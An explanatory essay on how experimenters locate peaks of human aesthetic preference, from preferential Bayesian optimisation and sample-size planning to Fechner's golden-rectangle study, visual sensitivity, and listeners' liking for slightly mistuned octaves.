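Harrison and colleagues tested the slider method by asking people to find the colours that best matched eight words, such as "lavender". They compared it with an older chain method in which each person chooses between the current colour and a random alternative. A new group of 322 people then rated how well the resulting colours matched the words. The slider method reached higher ratings in fewer turns, and it kept its advantage after they adjusted for its longer trials. Averaging ten people's settings at each turn raised the ratings further, but took ten times as many trials.

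The method can be slow when two features have to change together. If people like a higher x only when y is higher too, the best settings lie along a diagonal ridge, and someone who can move only one slider can't go far before liking drops.

### Choosing each pair from earlier answers

In preferential Bayesian optimisation, people choose between two options at a time, and a program picks each pair based on all the answers so far. According to *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021), the method suits many applications where nobody can measure the quantity of interest directly.

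In the version by González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, the program starts with a few random pairs. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats similar settings as likely to have similar values, so that each answer also provides information about neighbouring settings. From this the program estimates the probability that any setting would beat any other. It then repeats these steps:

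1. It draws at random one version of these probabilities that is still plausible given the answers.
2. It takes the setting that does best in that version, meaning the one with the highest average chance of beating all the others.
3. As the opponent, it picks the setting whose chance of winning against the first one is most uncertain.
4. The person chooses between the two, and the program updates the model.

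Early on, the plausible versions differ widely, so the random draw makes the program explore. As answers accumulate, the versions become more alike and the program concentrates on the most promising region. When the budget runs out, the program reports the setting with the highest average chance of winning.

González and colleagues tested this method on four mathematical functions with known optima, allowing 200 comparisons for each. It did better than choosing pairs at random and better than an earlier method that always chose the largest expected gain. On one function with two features, a method that learns about each option separately needed about 4,000 comparisons to come close to settling on an answer.

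These results may be too favourable, because no people took part. A computer generated every answer from the same logistic formula that the model assumes, whereas real people get tired and change their minds. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) addresses part of this problem by studying how random mistakes and differences in expertise affect the performance of different rules for choosing pairs.

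### Testing the peak against the proxy optimum

The decisive check is to show people the proxy optimum and the estimated peak side by side and ask which they prefer. This comparison needs new trials because the experimenter picked the estimated peak for doing best in the earlier data, and part of that success was probably luck, as with any top-scoring item. A fitted peak such as 6.67 may also be a setting that nobody has judged.

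The number of trials depends on how strong a preference the experimenter wants to detect. If a true share p of people prefer the peak, the number of independent comparisons needed is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

The 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% significance level, so if people had no preference, the test would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting the preference if it is real.

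| True share choosing the peak | Preference loss on the Bradley–Terry scale | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.10 | about 3,140 |
| 55% | 0.20 | about 780 |
| 60% | 0.41 | about 190 |
| 70% | 0.85 | about 47 |

If the true share is 52.5%, the 1,500 comparisons calculated earlier from the margin of error would give only about a 50% chance of detecting the preference.

Suppose a theory predicted that 5 was the best setting in the worked example. The preference loss would be 0.15 × 1.67²/2, or about 0.21, so about 55% of people would choose 6.67 over 5. The experimenter would therefore need close to 780 comparisons, even though the displacement of 1.67 is almost as large as the gap between neighbouring settings in the original series.

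The comparisons also have to be independent. Ten answers from each of 78 people give less information than one answer from each of 780, because one person's answers tend to be similar. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the experimenter needs about 1.9 times as many comparisons, or nearly 1,500.

Even if the test finds no significant difference, the interval indicates how much a designer could gain by changing the proxy optimum. Suppose 51% of 780 people choose the estimated peak. The true share probably lies between 47.5% and 54.5%, so the preference loss is unlikely to be more than about 0.18, though this doesn't prove that people like the two settings equally.

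### When people prefer different things

Pooling people's answers can produce a peak that is nobody's favourite. Suppose half of the raters like setting 3 best and the other half like 7 best. If each person's liking falls with the square of the distance from their favourite, the average is

½[−(x − 3)² − (x − 7)²] = −(x − 5)² − 4,

which has a single peak at 5. If each person's liking is narrow instead, such as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average has two peaks, close to 3 and 7.

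| Setting | Average liking, quadratic | Average liking, narrow bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −8 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −4 | 0.14 |
| 7 | −8 | 0.50 |

With bell curves, the two peaks merge into one when the standard deviation reaches 2, which is half the distance between the favourites. A single pooled peak therefore doesn't show that people agree.

Paired choices can give a different answer from averaged ratings. If people always choose the setting they like better, half choose 5 over 3 and half choose 3 over 5. Any two settings from 3 to 7 also tie, so the scale has a plateau instead of a peak at 5. When choices are noisier, the strength of people's preferences also affects the result. For example, if all the quadratic values are a tenth as large, about 58% would choose 5 over 3 under the Bradley–Terry formula. 5 could then win a head-to-head test even though both groups would rather have a different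 setting.

An experimenter needs enough answers from each person to draw individual preference curves, and Marjieh and colleagues had too few. When they split each listener's answers in half in their first study, the two resulting curves had a median reliability of only 0.39, too low to analyse. We therefore can't tell from their data whether the same listeners like both a slightly narrow and a slightly wide octave, or whether two groups each like one of them. They suggest collecting more answers per person and then using a program to look for groups with similar preferences.

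It also helps to look for people who answer unusually. In one example, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk examined the choices of an observer who stood out among 18. This person rated three of the video-processing methods differently but otherwise followed a broadly similar pattern, and they kept the data. Automatically removing such people could hide a minority whose preferences peak at a different point.

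### The wording of the question and the order of the options

The peak also depends on what the experimenter asks. Someone asked which of two photographs is more accurate may like the other one better. Someone asked which of two chords is more interesting may pick one they don't want to hear again.

Lahdelma and Eerola (2020), in *Cultural familiarity and musical expertise impact the pleasantness of consonance/dissonance*, compared seven terms that researchers have used interchangeably. They randomly assigned 407 people to rate the same intervals and chords for consonance, smoothness, purity, harmoniousness, tension, pleasantness or preference. Average ratings for smoothness and preference correlated at 0.94 among musicians but only 0.50 among non-musicians. Even pleasantness and preference correlated at only 0.80 among non-musicians.

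The question participants were asked could also change which option scored higher. Participants heard every chord both as piano notes and as simpler tones built from sine waves. According to Lahdelma and Eerola's fitted estimates, the sine-wave version scored 0.51 lower for preference on the five-point scale but 0.06 higher for smoothness. An experimenter who used smoothness as a proxy for preference would have picked the version that people liked less. The study compared separate chords, so it doesn't show a peak shifting along a continuous feature.

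Harrison and colleagues provide evidence of such a shift. Participants used sliders to change the speed, pitch and loudness pattern of three recorded sentences until the speaker sounded angry, happy or sad. To convey sadness, they made the speech slow and reduced its pitch range, and to convey happiness, they made it faster and higher. Two measures that seem closely related can also have slightly different peaks. Spehar and colleagues also measured how faint a texture could be before students failed to detect it. In the series from 0.2 to 1.7, students were best at detecting slopes of 0.8 and 1.1, but they preferred 1.1 and 1.4.

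The order or position of the options can matter too. If people tend to favour whatever they see on the left, the Bradley–Terry model can include this as a constant b:

P(left over right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_left − u_right + b))).

With b = 0.2, two equally liked options would split 55–45 in favour of the left one. An experimenter who always put the estimated peak on the left could mistake this bias for the preference that the 780 comparisons are meant to detect. Showing each option equally often on each side, as Spehar and colleagues did, largely cancels the bias. Earlier trials can also influence later ones, particularly in music, where one chord can change how the next sounds. Marjieh and colleagues therefore varied the pitch of the lower note randomly between trials to discourage listeners from hearing successive chords as related.

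## Did people prefer the shapes that theories of beauty predicted?

Two lengths are in the golden section when the ratio of the longer to the shorter equals the ratio of their sum to the longer. This ratio is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, and a golden rectangle has sides in that ratio. In the 1850s the German writer Adolf Zeising argued that it governs the proportions of nature and art, including the human body and the finest buildings. The architect Le Corbusier later based a design system called the Modulor on it. According to Plus Magazine, the system was supposed to automatically make everything from door handles to high-rise buildings harmonious. A designer who follows such a rule is optimising a reward derived from theory, with its optimum at 1.618.

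Existing buildings are weak evidence for the theory. *The rise of golden numberism* (Cain, 2026) reports that Le Corbusier published drawings indicating that he had used the golden ratio in buildings he had designed with other systems. In *Verschiedene Versuche, eine Grundform der Schönheit aufzustellen* ("Various attempts to establish a basic form of beauty", 1876), the German psychologist Gustav Fechner complained that theorists were too free to choose what to measure in bodies and buildings, and mostly considered the cases that fit. He therefore asked people about plain rectangles.

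### Fechner's ten rectangles

Fechner used ten rectangles of white card, each with the same area as an 80-millimetre square. He spread them on a black surface in a new random arrangement for each person. Over several years he asked educated people aged about 16 or more which one looked most pleasing, regardless of its possible uses. Often he also asked which looked least pleasing. People who could not decide between two rectangles gave half a vote to each. He collected 347 votes for the most pleasing rectangle and 245 for the least pleasing. His table separates men from women, and these percentages combine them:

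| Sides | Ratio | Most pleasing | Least pleasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1.00 | 3.0% | 27.8% |
| 5:6 | 1.20 | 0.2% | 19.7% |
| 4:5 | 1.25 | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| 3:4 | 1.33 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 20:29 | 1.45 | 7.7% | 1.2% |
| 2:3 | 1.50 | 20.6% | 0.4% |
| 21:34 (golden) | 1.62 | 35.0% | 0% |
| 13:23 | 1.77 | 20.0% | 0.8% |
| 1:2 | 2.00 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 2:5 | 2.50 | 1.5% | 35.7% |

*Experimental approach to the study of beauty* (Vico-Prieto, Cagigas and colleagues, 2016) gives the same figures for the golden rectangle and its two neighbours, but reports that 40.9% of people liked the 2:5 rectangle least and 31.9% liked the square least. Both percentages are higher than those in Fechner's own table.

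The experiment also tested two other theories. Wolff had argued for the square because it is the easiest shape to grasp. Others, including Heigelin, favoured simple whole-number ratios, partly because such ratios produce harmonious musical intervals. The square did badly, and simple ratios had no general advantage. The 3:4 rectangle, whose ratio corresponds to a musical fourth, received 2.4% of the votes, while the neighbouring 20:29 rectangle, whose ratio corresponds to no consonant interval, received 7.7%.

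The votes also give a rough estimate of preference loss. The Bradley–Terry model extends to a choice among ten options if the chance of choosing each one is proportional to exp(u), where u is its scale value. The preference loss is the natural logarithm of the golden rectangle's share of the votes divided by the share for the designer's shape. For a designer who followed Wolff and made everything square, the loss would be about 2.5, which means that 92% of people would choose the golden rectangle over the square. For a designer who used 2:3, it would be about 0.5, and 63% would choose the golden rectangle. These estimates assume that removing one rectangle would not change the odds between the others, but people who liked the golden rectangle would probably have switched to one of its neighbours.

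### What the 35% shows

The golden rectangle's lead over 2:3 is about 3.7 standard errors, too large to plausibly be due to chance. But Fechner tested no ratios between 1.50 and 1.62 or between 1.62 and 1.77, so the votes fit a peak at 1.60 or 1.65 as well as one at 1.618. He assigned the 35% to the interval from 1.558 to 1.692. His result supports a preferred range that includes the golden section, but it doesn't show that the exact ratio matters.

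Nearly two-thirds of people chose some other rectangle, and few people were sure of their choice. Most first told Fechner that the answer depended on what the rectangle was for, and he had to press them to choose. Many wavered between two, three or four rectangles. When he repeated the test with a few people later, they often picked a neighbour of their first choice.

The preference also did not extend to every group or every shape. Among 28 craftsmen, the golden rectangle received only 7 votes, compared with 5 for the square. Small children offered a golden rectangle or a square of coloured paper showed no clear preference. When Fechner asked people about dividing a horizontal line, they clearly preferred equal halves to the golden section, and for the upright of a cross they preferred a 1:2 division. The printed area in 40 novels he measured averaged almost exactly the golden ratio, but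 gallery paintings were considerably closer to square. He concluded that Zeising had discovered something real but overestimated it.

### The range effect

A range effect can arise when people with no strong preference avoid the extremes and choose something in the middle. Fechner anticipated this and put the golden rectangle off-centre, with six shorter rectangles and three longer ones.

This precaution was weaker than it looks. Fechner also said that each rectangle in a proper series should be longer than the last by the same factor, which makes the steps equal on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the middle of a range from 1 to 2.5 is √2.5, or about 1.58. The golden rectangle, at about 1.62, was therefore almost in the middle of the range, even though it was seventh in the series.

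In the title of a 1974 paper, Michael Godkewitsch called the golden section "an artifact of stimulus range and measure of preference". He found that participants tended to choose the average of the range whatever the ratios were, according to the summary in GeoGebra's *the esthetic satisfaction of a golden rectangle*. If that is the whole explanation, the favourite should move with the range, whereas an attraction to the golden ratio itself should keep it near 1.62.

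An older experiment fits neither prediction exactly. In 1917 the psychologist Edward Thorndike had college students rank twelve rectangles by how much they liked them. According to Vico-Prieto and colleagues, the ratios ran from 1.3 to 3.75, which puts the logarithmic middle at about 2.2. The rectangle with the best average rank had a ratio of 1.8, about a third of the way from the golden section to the middle. The range of ratios may have shifted people's choices partway toward the middle. But the rectangles all had the same height, so the more elongated ones were also smaller, and size may have affected the ranking.

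John Benjafield, in 1976, and Joachim Piehl, in 1978, removed that difficulty by making the areas equal, and both found preferences near the golden section. Equal areas rule out size but not a range effect, since Fechner's cards had equal areas too. Testing for a range effect requires varying the range while keeping the area constant.

### Attempts to repeat the result

In the 1990s Holger Höge tried to repeat Fechner's experiment with the same proportions, again using white cards on a black ground. Fechner's account was too imprecise to copy every detail, so Höge ran three slightly different versions. People did not prefer the golden section in any of them. Höge considered whether tastes had changed since the 1870s or whether the colour of the card mattered, and concluded that the golden section hypothesis is a myth.

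Earlier results were mixed. In 1908 Charles Lalo used Fechner's procedure and again found that the golden rectangle and its neighbours were popular. But Vico-Prieto and colleagues report that 27% of his participants chose one of the two most extreme rectangles, compared with 4.5% of Fechner's. In 1992 Frans Boselie found that people did not prefer the golden rectangle to one with a ratio of 1.5.

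Reviewers also disagree about what the whole series of studies shows. Green (1994), in *Mathematical and Historical Background to "All That Glitters"*, argues that the more careful experiments fairly consistently find an effect, although nobody has explained it convincingly. Phillips, Norman and Beers (2010), in *Fechner's Aesthetics Revisited*, say the most recent findings suggest that the effect is an anomaly or a product of Fechner's method. They cite Höge, as well as Green's published review, in support, even though Green's introduction defends the effect.

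Tests with more artistic objects have been inconclusive. Vico-Prieto and colleagues made black-and-white versions of five paintings by Piet Mondrian, moving the main vertical line so that it divided each picture in the golden ratio, in half, or a sixth of the way across. Students saw two versions side by side and had 1.5 seconds to choose the more beautiful one. They preferred the golden version to the one-sixth version, but not to the half version, and a second experiment with a different design gave the same result.

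This does little to support the golden section. Measured from the nearer edge, the golden line is about 38% of the way across, between the other two positions at 17% and 50%. A preference peak at 44% would produce the same results, and so would equal liking for everything from 38% to 50%. To locate the peak, the researchers would have needed to test more positions around the golden one.

Second-hand accounts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. To support the theory, Vico-Prieto and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Vladimir Konečni in which, they say, nearly half of the participants chose a vase with golden proportions. But Konečni's *The Vase on the Mantelpiece* reports three experiments with 91, 87 and 73 psychology students. It found no general preference for the golden vases and no sign in any of five tasks that the golden section mattered. When students placed the vases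 on a mantelpiece, they seemed to look for balance, and they responded more to a vase's area than to its shape.

### Different people, different rectangles

Part of the disagreement may come from averaging people who like different things. Thorndike noted that judgements vary enormously, although their average favours the golden section. In 1903 Roswell Angier asked nine people to divide a horizontal line at the most pleasing place, 72 times each. Only two regularly chose the golden section.

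Such variation could mean that people have stable tastes that differ, or that they have hardly any preference and choose almost at random. Fechner asked most people only once, so we can't tell from his votes which explanation is right. Chris McManus had each person make many paired comparisons, and in 1980 he reported that preferences across the whole group were weak, but that individuals had strong and stable preferences that differed widely. Later measurements of 79 people showed the same pattern.

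People can therefore have strong individual preferences among rectangles even when the group average has only a weak peak. A manufacturer that offers only one shape might please its customers almost as well, on average, with a shape away from the group's peak. But someone who uses that peak to design for a single customer could end up with a shape the customer likes much less than their favorite.

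Some of the variation in preference is related to art training. In *The Effect of Verbal Instruction and Artistic Background on the Aesthetic Judgment*, participants rated rectangles by how much they personally liked them. The average ratings of people without art training peaked around the golden section, but those of art-school students peaked at the square. The same theory could therefore appear right or wrong depending on where an experimenter recruited participants. In a chapter on individual differences in visual taste, Chamberlain writes that how much people's preferences agree depends strongly on the kind of object they are judging.

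### Birkhoff's order and complexity

The golden section theory covers only proportions. In 1933 the mathematician George Birkhoff proposed a measure for comparing shapes of many kinds:

M = O / C.

O is order, the harmony or symmetry in an object, and C is complexity, the effort of attention the object requires. An object scores well if it has a lot of order for its complexity.

Applying the formula requires deciding how to count order and complexity. As a simplified example, let order be the number of lines along which a shape can be folded onto itself, and complexity the number of its sides. A square has four fold lines and four sides, so M = 4/4 = 1. Any other rectangle has two fold lines and four sides, so M = 2/4 = 0.5.

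Under this scoring, the square is the proxy optimum among Fechner's ten shapes, but only 3.0% of people liked it most and 27.8% liked it least. The other nine rectangles tie, although their shares of the votes range from 0.2% to 35.0%. These nine have the same number of symmetries and sides, so a measure based only on those counts cannot explain preferences among them.

Phillips and colleagues tested a version of the measure on solid objects. They used a computer to make five sets of ten smooth shapes by repeatedly distorting a sphere, from 2 times for the simplest shape in each set to 31 times for the most complex. Each of 200 people saw one set, printed on a sheet in a random arrangement, and chose the most attractive shape.

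The researchers based complexity on how far an object's surface departed from a sphere. They based order on the directions the surface faced, which are spread evenly on a sphere and cluster as the object loses symmetry. More distortion therefore reduced order and increased complexity, so M was highest for the simplest objects. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne's rival theory predicted that liking would rise with complexity up to a moderate level and then fall.

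People's choices contradicted both predictions. The two most complex objects were the most popular, followed by the simplest. Birkhoff's measure rated the simplest object highest, which explains why people liked it but not why they liked the most complex objects more. Berlyne's theory predicted that people would prefer the objects of medium complexity, which they chose least often.

Phillips and colleagues thought that adding still more complex objects was unlikely to have produced Berlyne's curve, because people could see the whole range at once and few natural objects are more complex than the most distorted shape in the study. But if people prefer the most complex objects in a series, the results can't show where liking stops rising. The shapes also reminded some participants of hearts, faces or rocks, and these associations may have influenced their choices in ways that measures of order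 and complexity would miss.

The experiment shares another problem with the rectangle studies. People who agree to take part will name a favourite even if they hardly care, and none of the 200 people here refused to choose or complained that the task was impossible. A clear winner therefore does not by itself show that anyone would mind getting a different shape.

### Patterns that people see best

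A theory based on how vision works has done better. Spehar and colleagues proposed that people like the patterns their eyes and brains are most sensitive to. Sensitivity is therefore a theory-derived reward, and experimenters can measure it in the same people whose preferences it should predict.

Their strongest evidence comes from gratings, which are patterns of blurred light and dark stripes. The researchers used seven, from 0.25 to 16 stripe cycles per degree of the visual field, each twice as fine as the one before. They measured the faintest contrast at which each of 29 students could detect each grating, then had the students choose which of two gratings they preferred. Sensitivity was highest at 4 cycles per degree, and students liked that grating significantly more than the two coarsest and the two finest. With twofold steps between gratings, the experiment could have missed a smaller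 gap between the stripe fineness students detected best and the one they liked best.

Spehar and colleagues also checked for a range effect, in which students would favour the middle of whatever range they saw. They split the seven gratings into two overlapping series, one from 0.25 to 4 cycles per degree and the other from 1 to 16. A preference for the middle would have favoured 1 in the first series and 4 in the second, but each grating that appeared in both series was equally popular in the two. This check relies on each grating's share of wins, which also depends on its opponents, so it works best if students disliked the coarse gratings found only in the first series about as much as the fine ones found only in the second.

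The match was less exact for the grey textures, which vary in spectral slope. In the experiment described earlier, students preferred somewhat higher slopes than the ones they detected best. Spehar and colleagues then tested another 46 students on clearly visible textures with slopes from 0.5 to 2.5. This time they measured sensitivity as the smallest change in slope a student could notice when one of four textures differed from the rest.

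Students were best at telling textures apart at slopes around 1.75 and 2.0, with no significant difference between the two. But they liked 1.75 significantly more than 2.0, and their preferences peaked even lower, around 1.25 to 1.5. The preference peak was therefore below the slope at which people best told textures apart, but above the one at which they best detected a faint texture. A designer using sensitivity as a guide would have to choose which kind to measure, and the theory doesn't include a reason to prefer either.

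These two experiments are also an informal check on the range effect. The middle of the range rose from about 0.9 in the first experiment to 1.5 in the second, but the preferred slopes rose much less, from between 1.0 and 1.4 to between 1.25 and 1.5. The comparison is approximate because different students took part in each experiment.

Sensitivity predicted the group's average preferences better than it predicted any one person's:

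| Patterns and measure of sensitivity | Students | Correlation between group averages | Average correlation within individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures, detecting them | 22 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Textures, telling them apart | 46 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gratings, detecting them | 29 | 0.88 | 0.57 |

Random error explains some of the difference, since averaging over many students smooths out the errors in each student's results. But the average individual correlation was reliably above zero in all three experiments, so the link between sensitivity and liking is not just a product of averaging. The link is strongest for the gratings, which Spehar and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the patterns. A grating contains stripes of only one width, so a single measurement captures how well someone sees it, whereas a texture mixes coarse and fine detail.

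## Do listeners prefer exact simple frequency ratios?

Simple ratios, which did badly as a guide to rectangles, have a much longer history in music. Tradition credits Pythagoras with noticing that two plucked strings sound harmonious if their lengths are in a ratio such as 2:1 or 3:2. *Embodied Responses to Harmony and (Poly)Rhythm* (Di Stefano, Large and Spence, 2026) traces this idea from Pythagoras through Kepler and Euler to modern psychology. As a guide to tuning, this idea is a reward derived from theory, with an optimum at each exact simple ratio.

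Musicians measure the interval between two notes in semitones. If the notes have frequencies f₁ and f₂, the interval is

12 · log₂(f₂/f₁),

so an octave is 12 semitones and each semitone raises the frequency by about 5.9%. In just intonation, intervals have exact simple ratios. In equal temperament, the most common tuning in Western music, every interval is a whole number of semitones. The two systems agree on the octave but differ elsewhere, as these values from Kaklamani and Simserides (2025), in *Psychoacoustic study of simple-tone dyads*, show:

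| Interval | Simple ratio | Just intonation (semitones) | Equal temperament (semitones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major third | 5:4 | 3.86 | 4 |
| Perfect fourth | 4:3 | 4.98 | 5 |
| Perfect fifth | 3:2 | 7.02 | 7 |
| Major sixth | 5:3 | 8.84 | 9 |
| Octave | 2:1 | 12.00 | 12 |

### Two theories of consonance

Consonance is the pleasantness of notes that sound together. Theories of consonance depend on the fact that a sung or played note contains many frequencies at once, called partials. In an idealised note, the partials are harmonics, meaning whole-number multiples of the lowest frequency, so a note at 200 Hz also contains 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on. A pure tone contains only one frequency.

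The first theory, which Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the nineteenth century, is that an interval is consonant if its partials produce no roughness. When two partials are close in frequency, they drift in and out of step, and the sound grows louder and softer. These pulses are called beats, and their rate is the difference between the two frequencies, so tones at 440 and 442 Hz beat twice a second. At around 15 to 20 beats a second, listeners start to hear a roughness that most of them dislike. Notes at 200 and 300 Hz share a harmonic at 600 Hz, but if the upper note rises to 310 Hz, its second harmonic moves to 620 Hz and beats 20 times a second with the lower note's third harmonic.

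In 1965 Reinier Plomp and Willem Levelt linked this effect to the critical bandwidth, roughly the range of frequencies within which two partials interact in the ear. The interference model that Marjieh and colleagues used gives each pair of partials a dissonance of

D(x) = (4x · exp(1 − 4x))²,

where x is the distance between them in critical bandwidths. D is zero when the partials coincide and reaches its maximum of 1 at a quarter of a bandwidth. Around 500 Hz the bandwidth is about 98 Hz, so the worst rate is about 24 beats a second. The model weights each pair by the loudness of its partials and adds up the results.

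According to the second theory, harmonicity, an interval sounds pleasant if its partials resemble those of a single note. All the harmonics of 200 and 300 Hz are multiples of 100 Hz, so together they resemble one note at 100 Hz. The harmonicity model compares the partials with an ideal harmonic series at every possible pitch, and gives a high score if a few pitches fit much better than the rest. Some researchers think people like harmonic sounds because human voices are harmonic.

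Both theories predict that simple ratios sound most pleasant. McBride (2025) points out in the review *Musical consonance* that familiarity with Western music leads to much the same predictions, so experiments with ordinary intervals and instruments can't easily separate the explanations. Researchers need unusual tunings or tones to tell them apart.

### Two peaks around the exact ratio

Marjieh and colleagues used both. They ran 23 experiments and collected 235,440 judgements from 4,272 participants in the United States and South Korea, though people who took part in more than one experiment are counted more than once.

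In the broad test, 198 Americans rated intervals spanning 15 semitones, made from tones with ten harmonics. The smoothed ratings had eight peaks, which averaged 0.05 semitones from the nearest whole semitone. The octave peak was at 12.04 semitones (95% interval 11.97 to 12.11), which is compatible with the exact ratio. At this resolution, the results appeared to support the theories.

The fine test, which found the two octave peaks, also covered the major third and the major sixth and had 1,341 participants in all. Some heard harmonic tones and others heard pure tones. The ratings of harmonic tones peaked away from the exact ratios:

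| Interval | Exact ratio (semitones) | Peaks (semitones) | Displacement | Beats per second at the peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major third | 3.86 | 3.95 | 0.09 | 6.3 |
| Major sixth | 8.84 | 8.78 and 8.93 | 0.06 and 0.09 | 4.6 and 6.3 |
| Octave | 12.00 | 11.94 and 12.08 | 0.06 and 0.08 | 1.7 and 2.3 |

The major third may also have a lower peak, but that peak appeared in only 66% of resamples. Equal temperament does not explain the results, because the equal-tempered third and sixth are wider than the upper peaks, and a listener used to a piano should like the exact octave best.

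The beat rates in the table assume a lower tone of 250 Hz. The upper tone of a 12.08-semitone octave is then at 250 × 2^(12.08/12), or 502.3 Hz. The lower tone's second harmonic is at 500 Hz, so it beats against the upper tone about 2.3 times a second. Higher pairs of harmonics beat at multiples of that rate. The pairs coincide at the exact octave, and the beating stops.

Marjieh and colleagues suggest that listeners enjoy slow beats because they make the sound richer, an idea Hall put forward in 1973. If so, the double peak should disappear with pure tones, because two pure tones about an octave apart have no partials close enough to produce these beats. Harmonicity could still produce a single peak at the exact ratio. In the experiment, the double peaks disappeared and the curves became fairly flat.

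This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because pure tones lack everything else that harmonics contribute to a sound. Playing one harmonic tone to each ear would be a cleaner test, since it greatly weakens the beats and leaves every harmonic in place. Marjieh and colleagues did not try this because they could not ensure that online listeners would hear each tone in only one ear. Changing the pitch would be another test. If listeners want about 2.3 beats a second, their preferred wide octave should shrink from 12.08 to 12.04 semitones when the lower tone rises from 250 to 500 Hz. The fine test varied the lower tone only between 196 and 349 Hz, and the published peaks pool all the pitches.

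Earlier researchers had reported that listeners prefer octaves slightly wider than 2:1, so Marjieh and colleagues included the octave. Their wide peak agrees with that work, but a general liking for wide octaves would not produce a second peak on the narrow side. String stiffness cannot explain the wide peak either, because the synthetic tones in this test had exact harmonics. In a real string, stiffness spreads the partials slightly apart, so the best-aligned octave is a little wider than 2:1.

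### How much does the mistuning matter?

The fine test gives stronger evidence that preference peaks away from the exact ratio than that listeners like the exact ratio noticeably less. A dip of only 1% of the curve's range was enough to count as a gap between two peaks, so a double peak doesn't show that people would mind an exact octave. The study also didn't ask listeners to choose directly between exact and slightly mistuned octaves.

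Di Stefano and colleagues cite studies in which small departures from exact ratios made no difference to ratings of consonance. Many such studies compared a few fixed tunings, such as equal temperament and Pythagorean tuning, which builds its intervals from powers of 2 and 3. A major sixth is 9.00 semitones in equal temperament and 9.06 in Pythagorean tuning. Both are wider than the upper peak at 8.93, so comparing them could miss the preferred tunings. Marjieh and colleagues add that earlier work on tuning often had very few participants, sometimes only ten.

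McBride describes a German experiment with a more extreme result. Participants heard 15 intervals from 4.3 to 5.5 semitones and found the exact 4:3 fourth the least pleasant. This fits a dip in pleasantness at the exact ratio, but it conflicts with many experiments in which people liked the fourth. McBride treats it as a sign of how much results vary within a country.

If the preference is real, it affects how we judge historical tunings. A fifth above middle C has no audible beats in just intonation. It beats 0.89 times a second in equal temperament and 2.43 times in quarter-comma meantone, an older system that narrows the fifths to get pure major thirds. Marjieh and colleagues argue that listeners may enjoy these beats, which music theorists usually count as defects. The equal-tempered major third above middle C beats 10.38 times a second, which is probably fast enough to be unpleasant.

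### Rewarding slow beats

The original interference model penalises every beat, however slow, so it cannot have its optimum beside the exact octave. Marjieh and colleagues changed the formula for partials less than p critical bandwidths apart:

D*(x) = (x/p) · D(x) − q · (1 − x/p) · (1 − cos(2πx/p)),

with p = 0.096 and q = 1.632. A negative value means that the pair makes the sound more pleasant. For two partials near 500 Hz, the formulas give:

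| Beats per second | Original dissonance | Revised dissonance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.3 | 0.05 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 0.14 | −1.7 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Slow beats increase pleasantness up to about 7 a second, beyond which they start to reduce it. This limit rises with pitch because the critical bandwidth widens, which helps to explain why the beats at the preferred third and sixth are faster than those at the preferred octave. The beats at the third and sixth occur around 1,250 Hz, where 6.3 beats a second is about 0.035 critical bandwidths, compared with 0.024 for the octave's 2.3 beats a second at 500 Hz.

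The final model subtracts this revised interference score from a weighted harmonicity score. It reproduces the preference for slight mistuning, but Marjieh and colleagues introduced the slow-beats term to explain that result and chose the model's settings using the same two-note experiments. Even then, the fit was far from perfect. The number of peaks shared by the model and the listeners, divided by the number of distinct peaks found in either, averaged 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match. McBride warns that roughness models often overfit and recommends testing them on as wide a range of sounds as possible.

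The penalty for fast beats also has exceptions. Kaklamani and Simserides played pairs of pure tones to 70 Greek adults and asked whether they liked each pair. More than 80% liked a pair at 210 and 224 Hz, which beats 14 times a second, almost exactly the rate that the interference model scores as worst at that pitch. However, the participants tended to like low-pitched pairs of every kind, so pitch may have mattered more to them than the interval. McBride also doubts that yes-or-no answers suit this kind of research, because the experiment found no significant differences among 15 intervals.

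### A different tone has a different optimum

In the fine test, the preferred octave moved by less than a tenth of a semitone, but changing the partials moved it much further. Marjieh and colleagues made stretched tones by placing the second partial at 2.1 times the lowest frequency instead of 2 and spreading the other partials to match. If the lower tone is at 250 Hz, its second partial is at 525 Hz. The upper tone of an exact octave is at 500 Hz, so the two beat 25 times a second, close to the worst possible rate. The partials line up only when the interval is 12.84 semitones.

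Near the octave, the 194 people who heard these stretched tones most liked an interval of 12.78 semitones (95% CI 12.68 to 12.88). A designer who relied on the 2:1 ratio would have been off by 0.78 semitones. The interference model predicted the shift, but the harmonicity model didn't, because two stretched tones do not fit a harmonic series at any interval. An experiment with 68 Korean participants gave the same general result, as did one in which participants adjusted three-note chords with sliders. In those chords, the preferred distance between the outer notes was 12.80 semitones for stretched tones and 11.20 for compressed ones, whose partials line up at 11.11.

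Some real instruments, such as the bonang, a set of small gongs played in Javanese gamelan ensembles, also have partials that are not harmonics. Marjieh and colleagues combined an artificial bonang tone with a harmonic tone below it and had 170 Americans rate the intervals. Ratings peaked at 2.60, 4.80 and 11.98 semitones, with no reliable peak at the major third or the perfect fifth.

These peaks resemble the slendro, a gamelan scale that divides the octave into five roughly equal steps of 2.4 semitones. Nori Jacoby, one of the researchers, told Science News, in *Timbre can affect what harmony is music to our ears*, that the kind of instrument people play can strongly influence their scales. The match is suggestive but incomplete, because the ratings had no peaks at two of the slendro's notes, 7.2 and 9.6, and Western scales also contain the octave, so only the peaks at 2.60 and 4.80 are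 evidence for the slendro in particular.

McBride reports a similar shift for the carillon, a set of tuned bells. With ordinary harmonic tones, listeners preferred the major third to the minor third, but with carillon tones they preferred the minor third, as a roughness model had predicted. A score based only on the ratio between two notes has the same optimum for every instrument, so a designer who wants to predict these shifts has to calculate the score from the partials.

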